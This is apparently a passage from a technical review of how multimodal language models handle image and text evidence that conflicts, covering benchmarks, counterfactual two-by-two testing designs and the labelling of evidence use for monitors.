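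On arithmetic, five of the six models reacted more to damaged text. On the charts, all six reacted more to the damaged image.

The reversal remained when Ghosh and colleagues divided each shift by the accuracy that the model lost when it had only the damaged source. They did this in case the blur had destroyed more information in the charts than the character changes had in the reports. The reversal also remained when they replaced each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers, so bars and axes aren't the cause. Changing the correction for answer length affected the size of the differences but not their direction. The wording of the prompt mattered more. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from +0.81 to +0.06 when the prompt no longer presented the text as the main problem and the image as an attachment.

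The separate shifts suggest a simpler explanation than a change in how the models weigh their sources. The reversal could come mainly from the images, which contributed little on GSM8K and a lot on ChartQA-Conflict. Under the additive rule, damaging a source that contributes little has little effect, whatever its weight. On GSM8K, heavy damage to the image moved four of the models by less than 0.07, so they must have been getting almost nothing from the image even when it was sharp. On ChartQA-Conflict, damaging the image moved the same four by 2.0 to 3.5. The effect of damaging the text differed much less between the datasets, at 0.6 to 2.0 on GSM8K and 1.5 to 2.6 on ChartQA-Conflict.

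The scoring may explain why the arithmetic images contributed so little. The log-odds measure which answer the model prefers when it responds immediately, but most of these problems take several steps. The accuracy figures used for the correction probably come from answers with working, so the correction may compare two different abilities on the arithmetic items. When the models wrote out their solutions, they followed the source indicated by the sign of the log-odds in 75.4% of cases.

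The arithmetic items also differ from the other conflict items because their two sources don't disagree. A model that solves the typed problem has chosen which task to do and hasn't rejected the evidence in the image. ChartQA-Conflict is a better test of how models handle contradictory evidence because both sources address the same question. Its sources still aren't equally direct, since the report states the number while the model may have to find it in the chart. The two people who checked the items also helped write the study and knew its purpose.

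### The same test on frontier models

Ghosh and colleagues ran the chart test on two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. The models' interfaces don't provide the probabilities needed for log-odds, so the researchers counted answers instead. Both models' answers again changed more when the chart was damaged than when the text was. On GSM8K, where only GPT-5.6-Luna was tested, damaged text had the larger effect, as in most of the open models. Damaged text also had the larger effect on the chart test for InternVL2-8B, an open model that could likewise be tested only through its answers.

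The frontier result on charts is weaker than it looks because it relies on counts of answers, which have a ceiling. Even when the chart was lightly damaged, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of its usable answers. With an intact chart, it already followed the chart almost every time, so damaging the report could hardly raise that rate. A large difference between the effects of the two kinds of damage was therefore nearly guaranteed. The log-odds results for the six open models don't have this problem.

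A strong preference for one source can depend on how legible that source is. In the frontier data, both models stayed with the chart when it was lightly damaged but shifted sharply to the report when the damage was moderate or heavy.

### How close models come to ideal weighting

A model can adjust to a source's strength in the right direction but by too little. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared six vision-language models with an ideal observer, a calculation of how much each source should count given its reliability. As a source became less reliable, the models reduced its weight, but at only 11% to 82% of the ideal rate. Many of the answers copied the text.

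The ideal is easiest to state when the answer is a quantity. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate, for example, the ratio of two line lengths from a text version, an image or both. If a model's estimates from each source vary independently around the true value, the best weight for the text is:

w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

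where σ² is the variance of the estimates from that source alone. If the image estimates vary four times as much as the text estimates, the text should get a weight of 0.8. GPT-5 Mini's estimates from text were perfect, so it had every reason to rely on the text, but it still combined the two sources inefficiently. The sources in this experiment agreed, which means that poor weighting isn't limited to conflicts.

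The strength of each source may not even decide which one a model prefers. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) tested models on problems whose image, audio and text each led to a different answer, and found that models often preferred a source other than the one they handled best alone. This counts against the idea that models simply follow the source they handle best, but it is consistent with the additive rule, since a heavier weight can make up for weaker evidence.

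Training can also remove almost all of a source's influence. Xie and Alanwar gave a robot-control model substitute instructions that conflicted with the layout of the scene. In scenes where only the instruction had identified the task during training, the model followed the substitute 97% of the time. In scenes where the layout had always identified the task, it did so at most 1% of the time, although the instruction was just as legible. A second robot model, trained differently, followed the substitute on 28% of those same tasks, so this loss of influence isn't inevitable.

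### What blur and forced choices leave out

Most of the evidence for the additive rule comes from open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, because the method needs the probability of each answer. The larger versions that Barua and colleagues tested fit the same pattern, but they are far smaller than frontier models. Counts of answers can show that a frontier model's choice changes with legibility, but not whether the model blends its sources or switches between them.

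The damage is artificial too. Blur and random characters make a source hard to read without making it less true, and they are visible signs that something is wrong. A wrong caption in ordinary use is usually legible, so its text evidence would be as strong as a correct caption's. The rule therefore predicts that a model will follow either one over the same image equally often. The experiment with vaguer passages comes closer to ordinary text, but the wording of those passages makes the uncertainty explicit.

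The two-answer score also doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, which matters when a model is free to report a conflict. With equal weights and no prior, text evidence of 10 and image evidence of −10 give a score of 0, and so do two blank sources. A good answer would point out the clear contradiction in the first case and the lack of evidence in the second. Ghosh and colleagues also required a single answer, so neither study shows whether a model would report a conflict between evenly balanced sources if it could.

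## Retrieved text and images that contradict each other

In most conflict tests, a researcher chooses both sources and gives them to the model. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead searches for documents or images and uses what it finds to answer. If someone asks the price of a museum ticket, for example, the search might return a photograph of a price board showing £12 and a web page listing £15. Since no one designed this conflict, the correct price isn't known in advance.

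The photograph may be three years old or show another museum with the same name, or the web page may be wrong. A third result that put the price at "under £20" wouldn't contradict either. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), which deals with conflicts between texts, separates these cases. In a temporal conflict, every source was true at its own date. When sources describe different people who share a name, such as Jordan the basketball player and Jordan the university teacher, each can be accurate, and a good answer covers both. Answers are compatible if they differ only in granularity (how specific they are). Search results can therefore conflict even when none is false, and choosing one source over the others would then be a mistake.

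The search may also fail. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions need facts from several articles and images, failed searches returned irrelevant evidence and left out facts that the answer required. A common measure of retrieval, whether the first five results include anything relevant, does not detect these missing facts.

### Four conditions in CMC-Bench

Catapang built the Cross-Modal Conflict Benchmark (CMC-Bench) to test models on retrieved text and images that contradict each other. Its 3,768 items are drawn from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. The items cover factual, temporal, entity and granularity conflicts. Catapang decides for each item which source supports the correct answer, giving four conditions. The last two columns show how a model would do if it always followed the same source.

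| Condition | Image | Text | Always follows the image | Always follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Supports the correct answer | Supports the correct answer | Correct | Correct |
| Image-correct | Supports the correct answer | Contradicts it | Correct | Wrong |
| Text-correct | Wrong or swapped | Supports the correct answer | Wrong | Correct |
| Both-wrong | Doesn't support it | Doesn't support it | Wrong | Wrong |

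Catapang tested four open vision-language models and found that their accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when the evidence disagreed than when it was aligned. Some loss is unavoidable in the both-wrong condition, because the evidence there doesn't give the correct answer.

Catapang concludes that the models often lean toward one modality and don't reliably work out which source is right. Models that leaned toward text did especially badly when only the image was correct, but the table shows that this is almost true by definition. Comparing the image-correct and text-correct conditions would be better evidence of a lean, though the wrong sources in them may not be equally misleading. The wrong text contradicts the correct answer, whereas a swapped image might have nothing to do with the question. An irrelevant chart is probably easier to ignore than a false statement, so a model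 with no lean could still do better in the text-correct condition.

### Declining to answer and making something up

The strongest part of CMC-Bench is that it measures abstention and fabrication as separate failures, while many benchmarks merge them into one "hallucination" score. A model abstains if it declines to answer, and it fabricates if it gives an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, and Gemma-3n-E2B fabricated answers on 51.9%.

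Suppose two systems each abstain or fabricate an answer on 50 of 100 conflicts. The first abstains 45 times and fabricates 5 times, and the second does the reverse. A score that merged the two failures would be 50% for both, but the second system fabricates nine times as many answers. In the museum example, "I can't tell which price is current" would send the customer to the museum's website, while an answer of £18 would send them to the ticket desk expecting to pay the wrong price.

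Fabricating an answer is also different from following the wrong source. If the ticket really costs £15, a customer who is told £12 could trace the mistake to an old price board in the photograph, but a customer who is told £18 would find no source for it in the search results.

An abstention rate is harder to interpret than a fabrication rate. Abstaining is the best response when both sources are wrong, reasonable when one is right but nothing shows which, and overcautious when the evidence makes the right source clear. Qwen3-VL-4B's 31.7% abstention rate could include all three cases, so it would be much more useful if Catapang split it by condition.

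Al Nazi and colleagues compared models' abstentions with people's judgments. Asking models to reason step by step brought most of them closer to those judgments, but also made them more overconfident in the probabilities they gave their answers. Every test item listed abstention as one of five options. A deployed RAG system has no such list, so the model has to abstain without being offered the option.

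### Conflicts from real web searches

CMC-Bench still relies on a designer to decide which source is true. In *MERRIN*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used only conflicts that turned up in real search results. They wrote or adapted 162 questions that people might ask without mentioning a picture or video, but that each require some non-text evidence. One question is which year Safari overtook Internet Explorer, according to StatCounter data, and the answer is in a chart.

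Because no error had been planted, the annotators had to establish the correct answer themselves. The writer of each question recorded the answer, the reasoning and the URLs of the supporting sources. A second annotator then worked out the answer again from those sources and checked that the question was clear. Reviewers rejected 39.5% of the questions in the first round, and 45.3% of those passed after revision.

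Reviewers also looked for ways to answer without the non-text evidence. They split each question into parts and tried to answer every part with a text-only Google search. Then they ran up to 20 searches that included the known answer, looking for any page that revealed it. A question passed only if both attempts failed on at least one part.

This procedure should catch a misread chart, but it is less likely to catch a badly chosen source, because the second annotator starts from the web addresses that the first one recorded. Naming the data provider in the question, as in the Safari example, removes much of that risk. A substantial minority of the questions also have answers that change over time, and web pages can disappear.

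The table shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro, which powered the best search agent, scored as Wang and colleagues gave it more help. Each score is the average of three runs.

| What the model could use | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 24.7% | 1.6 |
| Its built-in search | 29.0% | 1.1 |
| A search agent with tools for web pages and videos | 40.1% | 2.8 |
| The same agent, with the correct sources added to its search results | 43.4% | 3.8 |
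| The agent's tools and only the correct sources | 45.5% | 2.3 |
| The correct sources placed directly in the prompt | 47.7% | 2.0 |

Five undergraduates, working without AI tools, scored 71.4% on a random sample of about 50 questions. The agent scored 40.1% on all 162, so the comparison is approximate. Reviewers had revised or dropped questions that ChatGPT with web browsing consistently answered correctly. That selection partly explains the low scores, and they don't estimate how often ordinary searches mislead a model.

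Conflicting sources can't explain most of the failures, because the model got more than half of the questions wrong even with only the correct sources in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 45.5%, a gain of only three or four questions, which is less than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take this gain as confirmation that distracting web results harm the agent's reasoning.

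The agent correctly answered 55.2% of the questions that only required combining several facts, 57.1% of those that only involved conflicting evidence, and 34.5% of those that did both. Conflict may therefore lower accuracy most when the agent also has to combine several facts. However, the three groups contain different questions, which may differ in other ways, and the first two groups together have only about 43 questions because 73.5% of the benchmark is in the third.

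The agent also favored text when it searched for sources. Text made up 87.7% of the evidence it retrieved, compared with 31.4% of the sources the annotators had recorded and 53.2% of those the undergraduates used. Some of this may be because search engines return text more readily. A model can't use evidence from a video it never opened, and a test that supplies both sources would miss this failure.

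When the agent did open a video, a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, processed it and returned a written report. The main model had to compare that report with the text it had read, so a conflict between video and text became largely a conflict between two texts.

The conflicts in MERRIN, like most natural conflicts, have no aligned versions in which the sources agree. The annotators' records also have no field for the competing answer or the page that supports it, so a tester would have to read the agent's search history to find out what misled it.

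### The same passage as text and as a picture of text

A RAG system may receive a web page as plain text or as a screenshot. The words are the same in both, so any difference in the answers must come from the format. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tests 13 models with both formats, using passages that contradict what each model learned in training. The image version contains only the passage, in black type on a white background.

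For each format, the researchers measured how often the model followed the passage, counting an item only if all three of its responses gave the passage's answer. With F_image and F_text for the two rates, their image-over-text gap is:

100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

A positive gap means that the model follows the passage more often when it is shown as a picture than when it is given as text. With a single passage, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each of ConflictQA and NQ-Swap, though several gaps were tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap on both. Its gap of 42.86 on ConflictQA corresponds to following about 53% of the passages as pictures and 21% as text.

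The researchers then gave the models two passages with different false answers, one as text and one as an image. They also swapped the passages' formats so that neither format always had the more convincing content. The table shows the gaps for five models on ConflictQA. The last column shows the share of items on which the model's answer switched from one passage to the other when their order changed.

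| Model | One passage | Picture first, text second | Text first, picture second | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.86 | +79.41 | +84.62 | 4.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.29 | +1.80 | +63.37 | 16.10% |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.64 | −38.24 | +79.25 | 48.57% |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | −93.03 | +58.77 | 66.55% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 | −81.64 | −85.65 | 0.89% |

Qwen3-Omni and InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever passage came second. Eight of the 13 models reversed their overall preference on ConflictQA when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-v1.6-34B had opposite preferences that held in either order, so format matters to some models regardless of order.

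The order effect was generally weaker on NQ-Swap. Its two passages are nearly identical except for the answer, while those in ConflictQA are separate pieces of writing. The researchers suggest that format matters more when the passages differ more. Real search results usually resemble ConflictQA in this respect.

Part of a model's preference may come from how it prepares images. LLaVA divides an image into views of 336 by 336 pixels. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-VL do the same, its gap on NQ-Swap fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. Small views could make a printed passage harder to read, and so make the model less likely to follow it. But preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen2.5-VL does barely changed LLaVA's gap, so legibility isn't the whole explanation.

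In a more realistic RAG test, the researchers mixed one useful passage with nine irrelevant ones. Turning the useful passage into a picture improved the answers, especially when it was in the middle of the list, where models often overlook information. The researchers suggest this as a way to direct a model's attention. But the useful passage was the only picture in the list, so a fair test would include irrelevant pictures too.

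These experiments cover only images of text. A photograph of the museum's price board shows the board's surroundings and signs of its age, which a screenshot lacks, and a chart takes more interpretation than a sentence.

### Evidence against memory

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MMKC-Bench to study cases where a model's memory disagrees with all the search results it receives. The false evidence pairs an image with text that misdescribes it. In recognition items, the text gives the wrong name, such as "White House" for the Sydney Opera House. Fact items name the subject correctly but change a detail, such as Elon Musk's birth year. A small third group gives the wrong meaning for a gesture, emotion or symbol.

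The researchers first recorded each model's answer without the false evidence and treated it as the model's memory. They then supplied the evidence and counted how often the model kept its original answer, switched to the false one or gave neither. A later version by Jia, Du and colleagues reports four models in detail. With one piece of evidence and multiple-choice questions, these models kept their original answer 49% to 67% of the time and switched to the false one 27% to 41% of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models rely more on their memory than on external evidence, unlike the text-only models in earlier research.

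The two main kinds of item give quite different results.

| Model | Recognition: original answer | Recognition: false answer | Facts: original answer | Facts: false answer | Facts, open-ended: original answer | Facts, open-ended: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81% | 15% | 50% | 48% | 26% | 62% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% | 41% | 46% | 45% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 11% | 54% | 43% | 36% | 47% |
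| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 22% | 56% | 41% | 46% | 35% |

Most of the models' apparent tendency to rely on memory comes from the recognition items, which don't test memory alone. When the question is "What is the building in the image?" and the image shows the Sydney Opera House, a model that gives the right name is using both the image and its memory of what the building looks like. The fact items test memory more directly, because a birth year isn't visible in a photograph. On those, the models were almost evenly divided in the multiple-choice format, and three of the four followed the false evidence more often when they wrote their own answers.

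How often the models accepted a false claim depended even more on which fact was false. In the multiple-choice test, the four models accepted a false birth year 64% to 96% of the time but a false occupation only 2% to 11% of the time. They may have accepted the false years because they hadn't learned the real ones.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, provide evidence against that explanation. They built 37,970 pairs, each matching a celebrity, building or artwork with a false statement about it, and drew partly on MMKC-Bench for the celebrities. For each of seven models, they kept only the pairs whose subject the model could identify and whose true fact it could recall when given no false statement. The models still gave the true birth year no more than 7% of the time when given a false one, perhaps because they were less confident about birth years than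 about occupations.

Paraselli and colleagues also asked each question in two ways, naming the subject in one and showing a picture of it in the other. The false statement was text in both versions. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized country for 2% of buildings when they were named and 83% when they were pictured. For questions about who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rates were 4% and 52%. The gap varied widely between facts and models, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap. Even so, the pictures in MMKC-Bench's questions may explain some of the difference between its results and those of text-only research.

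The cause seems to be when the model identifies the subject. When the question names the subject, early layers connect the name with the false statement, which suppresses the components that normally add memorized facts. A pictured subject takes more layers to identify, and by then those components have already added the facts. In three smaller models, disabling the components moved answers about pictured subjects toward the false statement and had much less effect on answers about named subjects. Blocking the connection between the name and the false statement moved answers back toward the memorized facts.

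### Why the check on memory comes first

If the system answers "£15" to the museum question, it may have memorized the price and used neither retrieved result. Researchers can't attribute the answer to the web page until they have also asked the model the question without any evidence.

A single answer may be a guess, so *Same Semantics* asked each question five times in a multiple-choice format and kept it only if all five answers agreed. The options included "none of the above", and a model that chose it had to supply its own answer. *Same Semantics* then paired each agreed answer, taken as the model's belief, with a passage that contradicted it, even if the belief was false and the passage true. Assuming instead that models believe the truth would put some items in the wrong group.

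This check and other filtering cut ConflictQA's 9,544 items to 4,049 for GPT-4o and only 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. Each model therefore answers a different set of questions, which weakens comparisons between them. The remaining items also favor questions on which a model's answers are firm, so the results may not apply where its recall is only partial.

*CoRe-MMRAG* (2025), a method for reconciling conflicting sources, builds a similar step into the RAG system itself. The model answers from memory, then selects the most relevant evidence and answers from that, and finally combines the two answers.

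Without searching, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of MERRIN's questions correctly, while the best search agent answered 40.1%. The agent might therefore have been able to answer as many as three-fifths of the questions it got right from memory alone.

CMC-Bench's both-wrong condition partly checks whether a model is answering from memorized data. Neither source supports the correct answer in that condition, so a correct response is probably memorized or a guess. ChartQA and MMMU are public, so a model may have memorized their answers. Counting the correct responses would still understate memorization, because false evidence can lead a model to give a wrong answer even when it has memorized the right one, as happened with the birth years.

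## Labelling what the model used on each item

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of three cups with the caption "five cups", and it answers "five" when asked how many there are. This item could be given three different labels. The correct source is the photograph, if the dataset's rule is to trust the image over the text. The source that matches the answer is the caption. The source that changed the answer is unknown, because the model might have answered "five" regardless of the caption.

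An evidence-use label records what changed the model's answer, and checking a monitor requires this kind of label. Labels for the correct source or the source that matches the answer don't qualify, because the correct source is the same for every model and the matching source only describes the output. To find out what changed the answer, a tester has to change a source and run the model again. A counterfactual input is a copy of an item with one source changed and everything else kept the same.

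### Matching a source without using it

A model's guess can match a source by luck, especially if one answer is common. In *ModaLens* (2026), a study of medical models that receive a scan and a written report, one model given only the question scored 84.6%, which is exactly the share of questions whose answer was "yes".

A memorized belief can also match, as with the museum ticket price.

Finally, either of two sources may be enough to produce the model's answer. If the photograph and the caption both indicate five, changing only one of them may leave the answer at "five", and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this problem, called overdetermination, for the parts inside a neural network. Tests that change one cause at a time systematically miss causes that are each sufficient.

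### The two-by-two grid

Testing the model on every combination of the two sources solves much of this problem. If the photograph and the caption can each indicate three or five, there are four combinations: two aligned items, a conflict item and its mirror. The table gives invented probabilities that a model answers "five".

| | Text says three | Text says five |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows three | 0.02 | 0.85 |
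| Image shows five | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Let P(i, t) be the probability of "five" when the image shows i cups and the text says t. Changing the text from three to five raises this probability by 0.83 if the image shows three cups and by 0.88 if it shows five. The text effect is the average of the two:

½ × {[P(3,5) − P(3,3)] + [P(5,5) − P(5,3)]} = ½ × (0.83 + 0.88) = 0.855

The image effect is calculated in the same way:

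½ × {[P(5,3) − P(3,3)] + [P(5,5) − P(3,5)]} = ½ × (0.08 + 0.13) = 0.105

The two effects add up to 0.96, which is the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.98. On the conflict item where only the text supports "five", changing the text to "three" cuts the probability of "five" from 0.85 to 0.02. If the model answered "five" on that item, the evidence-use label is "text".

The interaction measures how much the effect of one source depends on the other:

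P(5,5) − P(5,3) − P(3,5) + P(3,3) = 0.98 − 0.10 − 0.85 + 0.02 = 0.05

It is small here, so the text matters about equally whatever the image shows. Other invented models give very different patterns.

| Pattern | Both three | Only image five | Only text five | Both five | Text effect | Image effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the text | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.855 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
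| Uses the image | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Has memorized "five" | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Needs both sources | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Needs either source | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.485 | 0.475 | −0.91 |

A model that has memorized the answer "five" matches the image on one conflict item and the text on the other, though neither source has much effect on its answer. A model that always picks the first option would give the same answers if "five" were always listed first, so it is also important to balance the order of the options.

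The models in the last two rows have nearly identical average effects but behave in opposite ways. One answers "five" only when the sources agree on it, while the other does so when at least one source supports it. Publishing only the averages would hide this difference.

The image's share of the total effect also depends on the scale. In probabilities, it is 0.105/0.96, or 11%. In log-odds, which stretch differences near 0 and 1, the text effect is 5.86 and the image effect is 1.93, so the image's share is 25%. Both figures are valid, but a study should choose its scale before looking at the results.

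### Repeated runs and undecided items

Many commercial models don't provide probabilities, so the tester has to run each combination repeatedly and count the answers. Twenty runs per combination are enough to show that the text has an effect, but the image effect of 0.105 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, so the true image effect could be zero. With 100 runs, the margin falls to about 0.05, which is enough to show that the image also has some effect.

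The tester has to set a threshold in advance for how large an effect counts as using the image, because more runs can't settle whether 0.105 is large enough. The tester also has to mark items too close to the threshold as undecided. It is better to report the number of undecided items than to force each one into "image" or "text", because forced labels would later penalize a monitor for disagreeing with what is effectively a random choice.

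### Choosing what to swap in

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) use log-odds from the same four combinations to calculate image, text and interaction terms for single items. Their software searches for a replacement image and text that stay close to the originals but change the model's answer.

The method was tested on two classifiers, each trained to use a known source. Each input paired a picture of a number with a text record containing a different number. One classifier was trained to report the number in the picture, and the other to report the number in the text. The method identified the correct source on all 100 inputs for each classifier. A common alternative, which estimates influence from the model's gradients, identified the text as the source on only 12% of the text classifier's inputs.

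This is better validation than most labelling methods have, but the classifiers are easy cases because each needs only one source. Hasić and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 published dermatology cases. The interaction made up 28% to 38% of the total, depending on the length of the case description, so a plain "image" or "text" label would often omit a large part of it. The results also depend on which replacements the search finds.

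A replacement image nearly always differs from the original in more than the fact being tested. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, measured the effect of these other differences. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain finding was present, and then replaced the X-ray with another patient's, using one for which the correct answer was the opposite and one for which it was the same. The table shows how often four models changed an answer that had been correct.

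| Model | Opposite correct answer | Same correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B sometimes changed its answer when the image changed, but hardly more often when the finding changed too than when it stayed the same. A tester who used only the opposite-answer swap might have concluded that Mistral-Small-4-119B used the finding on 15% of these items.

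The results for Qwen3-VL-32B are more worrying for item-by-item labels, because the model clearly uses the image overall but changed about a quarter of its correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the same correct answer. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a finding can be obvious in one patient and faint in another. Random variation between runs probably explains little, since 0.7% of a text-only model's answers changed when Lotfinia and colleagues repeated identical calls. A label based on a single swapped image is therefore unreliable. For the cups, a tester should also try other photographs of three cups and other wordings of the same caption.

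### Sensitivity and invariance

If a question asks about only one source, the answer should change when that source is changed and stay the same when the other is. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (Ra, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests both expectations using AVHBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about video clips. Some questions ask whether an object makes a sound, and others ask whether it is visible.

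For the sensitivity test, Ra and colleagues replaced the source that the question asks about with one from another clip whose annotation gives the opposite answer. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly both before and after the swap, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. They average the results for changes from yes to no and from no to yes.

The invariance test replaces the other source with one from a random clip. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer is an invariance violation, even from wrong to right. A model that always answers "yes" has no violations, so this measure means little without the sensitivity score.

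There are 1,621 sensitivity pairs and 1,738 invariance pairs. The table shows the average results for VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni.

| The question is about | Sensitivity | Invariance violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 28.0% | 26.3% |
| Video | 60.0% | 7.7% |

On questions about sound, changing the video altered the answer in about a quarter of the pairs. A control partly separates two causes of the low sensitivity. The models' average sensitivity across both kinds of question was 59.7% when they received only the source that the question asked about, and 44.0% when they received both. The models therefore failed about 40% of the pairs even without a second source to distract them, and adding it made them fail more.

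Ra and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the source needed to answer the question. This raised sensitivity to 58.3% for sound and 70.1% for video, and cut violations to 9.2% and 3.9%.

These tests are better suited to measuring a model overall than to labelling what it used on each item. Only 679 items have both kinds of pair, and no test changes both sources at once, so the interaction between the sources remains unknown.

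Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on conflicts between images and captions in *Grounding on Request*, telling three small open models which source to use. When asked to use the image, the models were correct 55.5% of the time on average, but correct both before and after an edit to the image 36.7% of the time. About a third of the correct answers therefore failed to follow the image when it changed. When the models were asked to use the caption, the figures were 84.8% and 78.4%.

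A model that doesn't follow an edit to an image may have been unable to find the edited detail, rather than have ignored the image. In a test on frames from news videos, cropping the frame around the relevant evidence raised the success rate of one version of Qwen3.5-4B from 20.2% to 48.6%.

### Training on complete and incomplete grids

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, use the two-by-two grid for both testing and training. They take two music clips with different answers to a question such as "Is there a cello sound?" and combine each image with each soundtrack. For each combination, they measure the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, and from these differences they calculate the audio and image effects. Their Shortcut Index is the image's share:

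|image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|)

The image's share of the influence on an answer should be 0 when the question is about sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni it averaged 0.478, so the image affected these answers about as much as the audio did. The image effect also depended on the soundtrack, averaging 1.20 when the audio supported "yes" and 2.16 when it supported "no", so swapping the image under only one soundtrack would have given a misleading figure.

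Ma and Lin then trained a version of the model on such grids, labelling each combination with the answer supported by the source the question asks about. For a question about sound, a complete grid pairs each image once with each answer, so the image gives no clue to the answer. If one of the swapped combinations is missing, one image always comes with the same answer, and the model can still learn to rely on that image.

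The table shows how the model answered 510 new conflict items about sound after different kinds of training.

| Training | Audio-following | Image-following | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 42.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |
| All four combinations | 61.3% | 30.5% | 8.2% |
| Three of the four combinations | 45.1% | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| One source removed instead of swapped | 43.8% | 41.6% | 14.6% |
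| Swapped combinations labelled as mismatches | 33.6% | 29.9% | 36.5% |

Training on the complete grid worked best, but including the unreadable answers exaggerates its lead. Many of them contained a clear answer in a broken format. When those answers are excluded, audio-following was 67.0% after training on the complete grid and 55.1% after training on three of its four combinations. Training on three combinations also achieved about 80% of the complete grid's reduction in the Shortcut Index.

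In the main version of the experiment, which trained the whole language model on complete grids, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224 on new questions about sound, and from 0.392 to 0.218 on questions about everyday sounds from another dataset. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than facts about instruments.

Written reasoning makes the labels harder to obtain. Ma and Lin found that once a model has written its reasoning, its answer depends far more on that text than on the image or sound. In one test, they had the model reason about an original clip and then reused that reasoning for all four combinations. Because the reasoning was fixed, the test can't detect when an image changes the answer by changing the reasoning. Labels for a model that reasons before answering should therefore come from runs where it writes new reasoning for each combination.

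### When changing one source affects the other

A serious objection to all these tests is that changing the caption may also change how the model processes the photograph. There is good evidence of such interference between sources. *Who Wins the Conflict?* traces text preference in audio models to components that process the text and suppress the audio.

In *ModaLens*, overall, swapping the scan changed the model's answer more often when the model did not also have the report, but the opposite was true for two findings.

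One could reply that an evidence-use label records the total effect of changing a source, by whatever route. If the caption makes the model answer "five" by suppressing the photograph's influence, the caption still changed the answer. This reply is reasonable for a monitor meant only to identify the influential source, but not for one also meant to explain how that source had its effect.

Changing one source to see whether the answer changes may not show which source the model used, because the disagreement itself can affect the answer. Suppose a picture shows three Olympic rings and the caption says five. The model answers "five", and when the tester changes the caption to "three", it answers "three". The model may have taken "five" from the caption. Or it may have ignored both sources because they conflicted, answered from memory that there are five Olympic rings, and used the sources only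 once they agreed.

Dassen and colleagues' tests can separate these explanations because the sources still disagree after each edit. If the caption changes from "five" to "seven", a model that takes its answer from the caption should say "seven", while one that answers from memory should still say "five". Adding a third value to both sources gives nine combinations, six of which are conflicts.

Replacing a source is also more reliable than deleting it. A model might normally use the caption but fall back on the photograph when there is no caption. If both give a count of five, deleting the caption leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model had used the caption. Changing the caption to "three" would change the answer and reveal the caption's influence.

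Disabling parts of the model would leave the evidence unchanged, but it can have the same problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes backup attention heads, which can take over when another head stops working, so the answer may stay the same even if the disabled part normally produces it.

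## Testing evidence-use monitors against conflict labels

When a model answers "five" to the item with three cups and a caption that gives the number as five, a monitor could correctly detect that the sources disagree, predict the model's answer, or identify the caption as the source that changed the answer. Only the last is a report of evidence use, and it is the hardest to label. Most published tests use one of the easier labels, so a high score is often weak evidence that a monitor can identify the source behind an answer.

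### Monitors that read the reasoning

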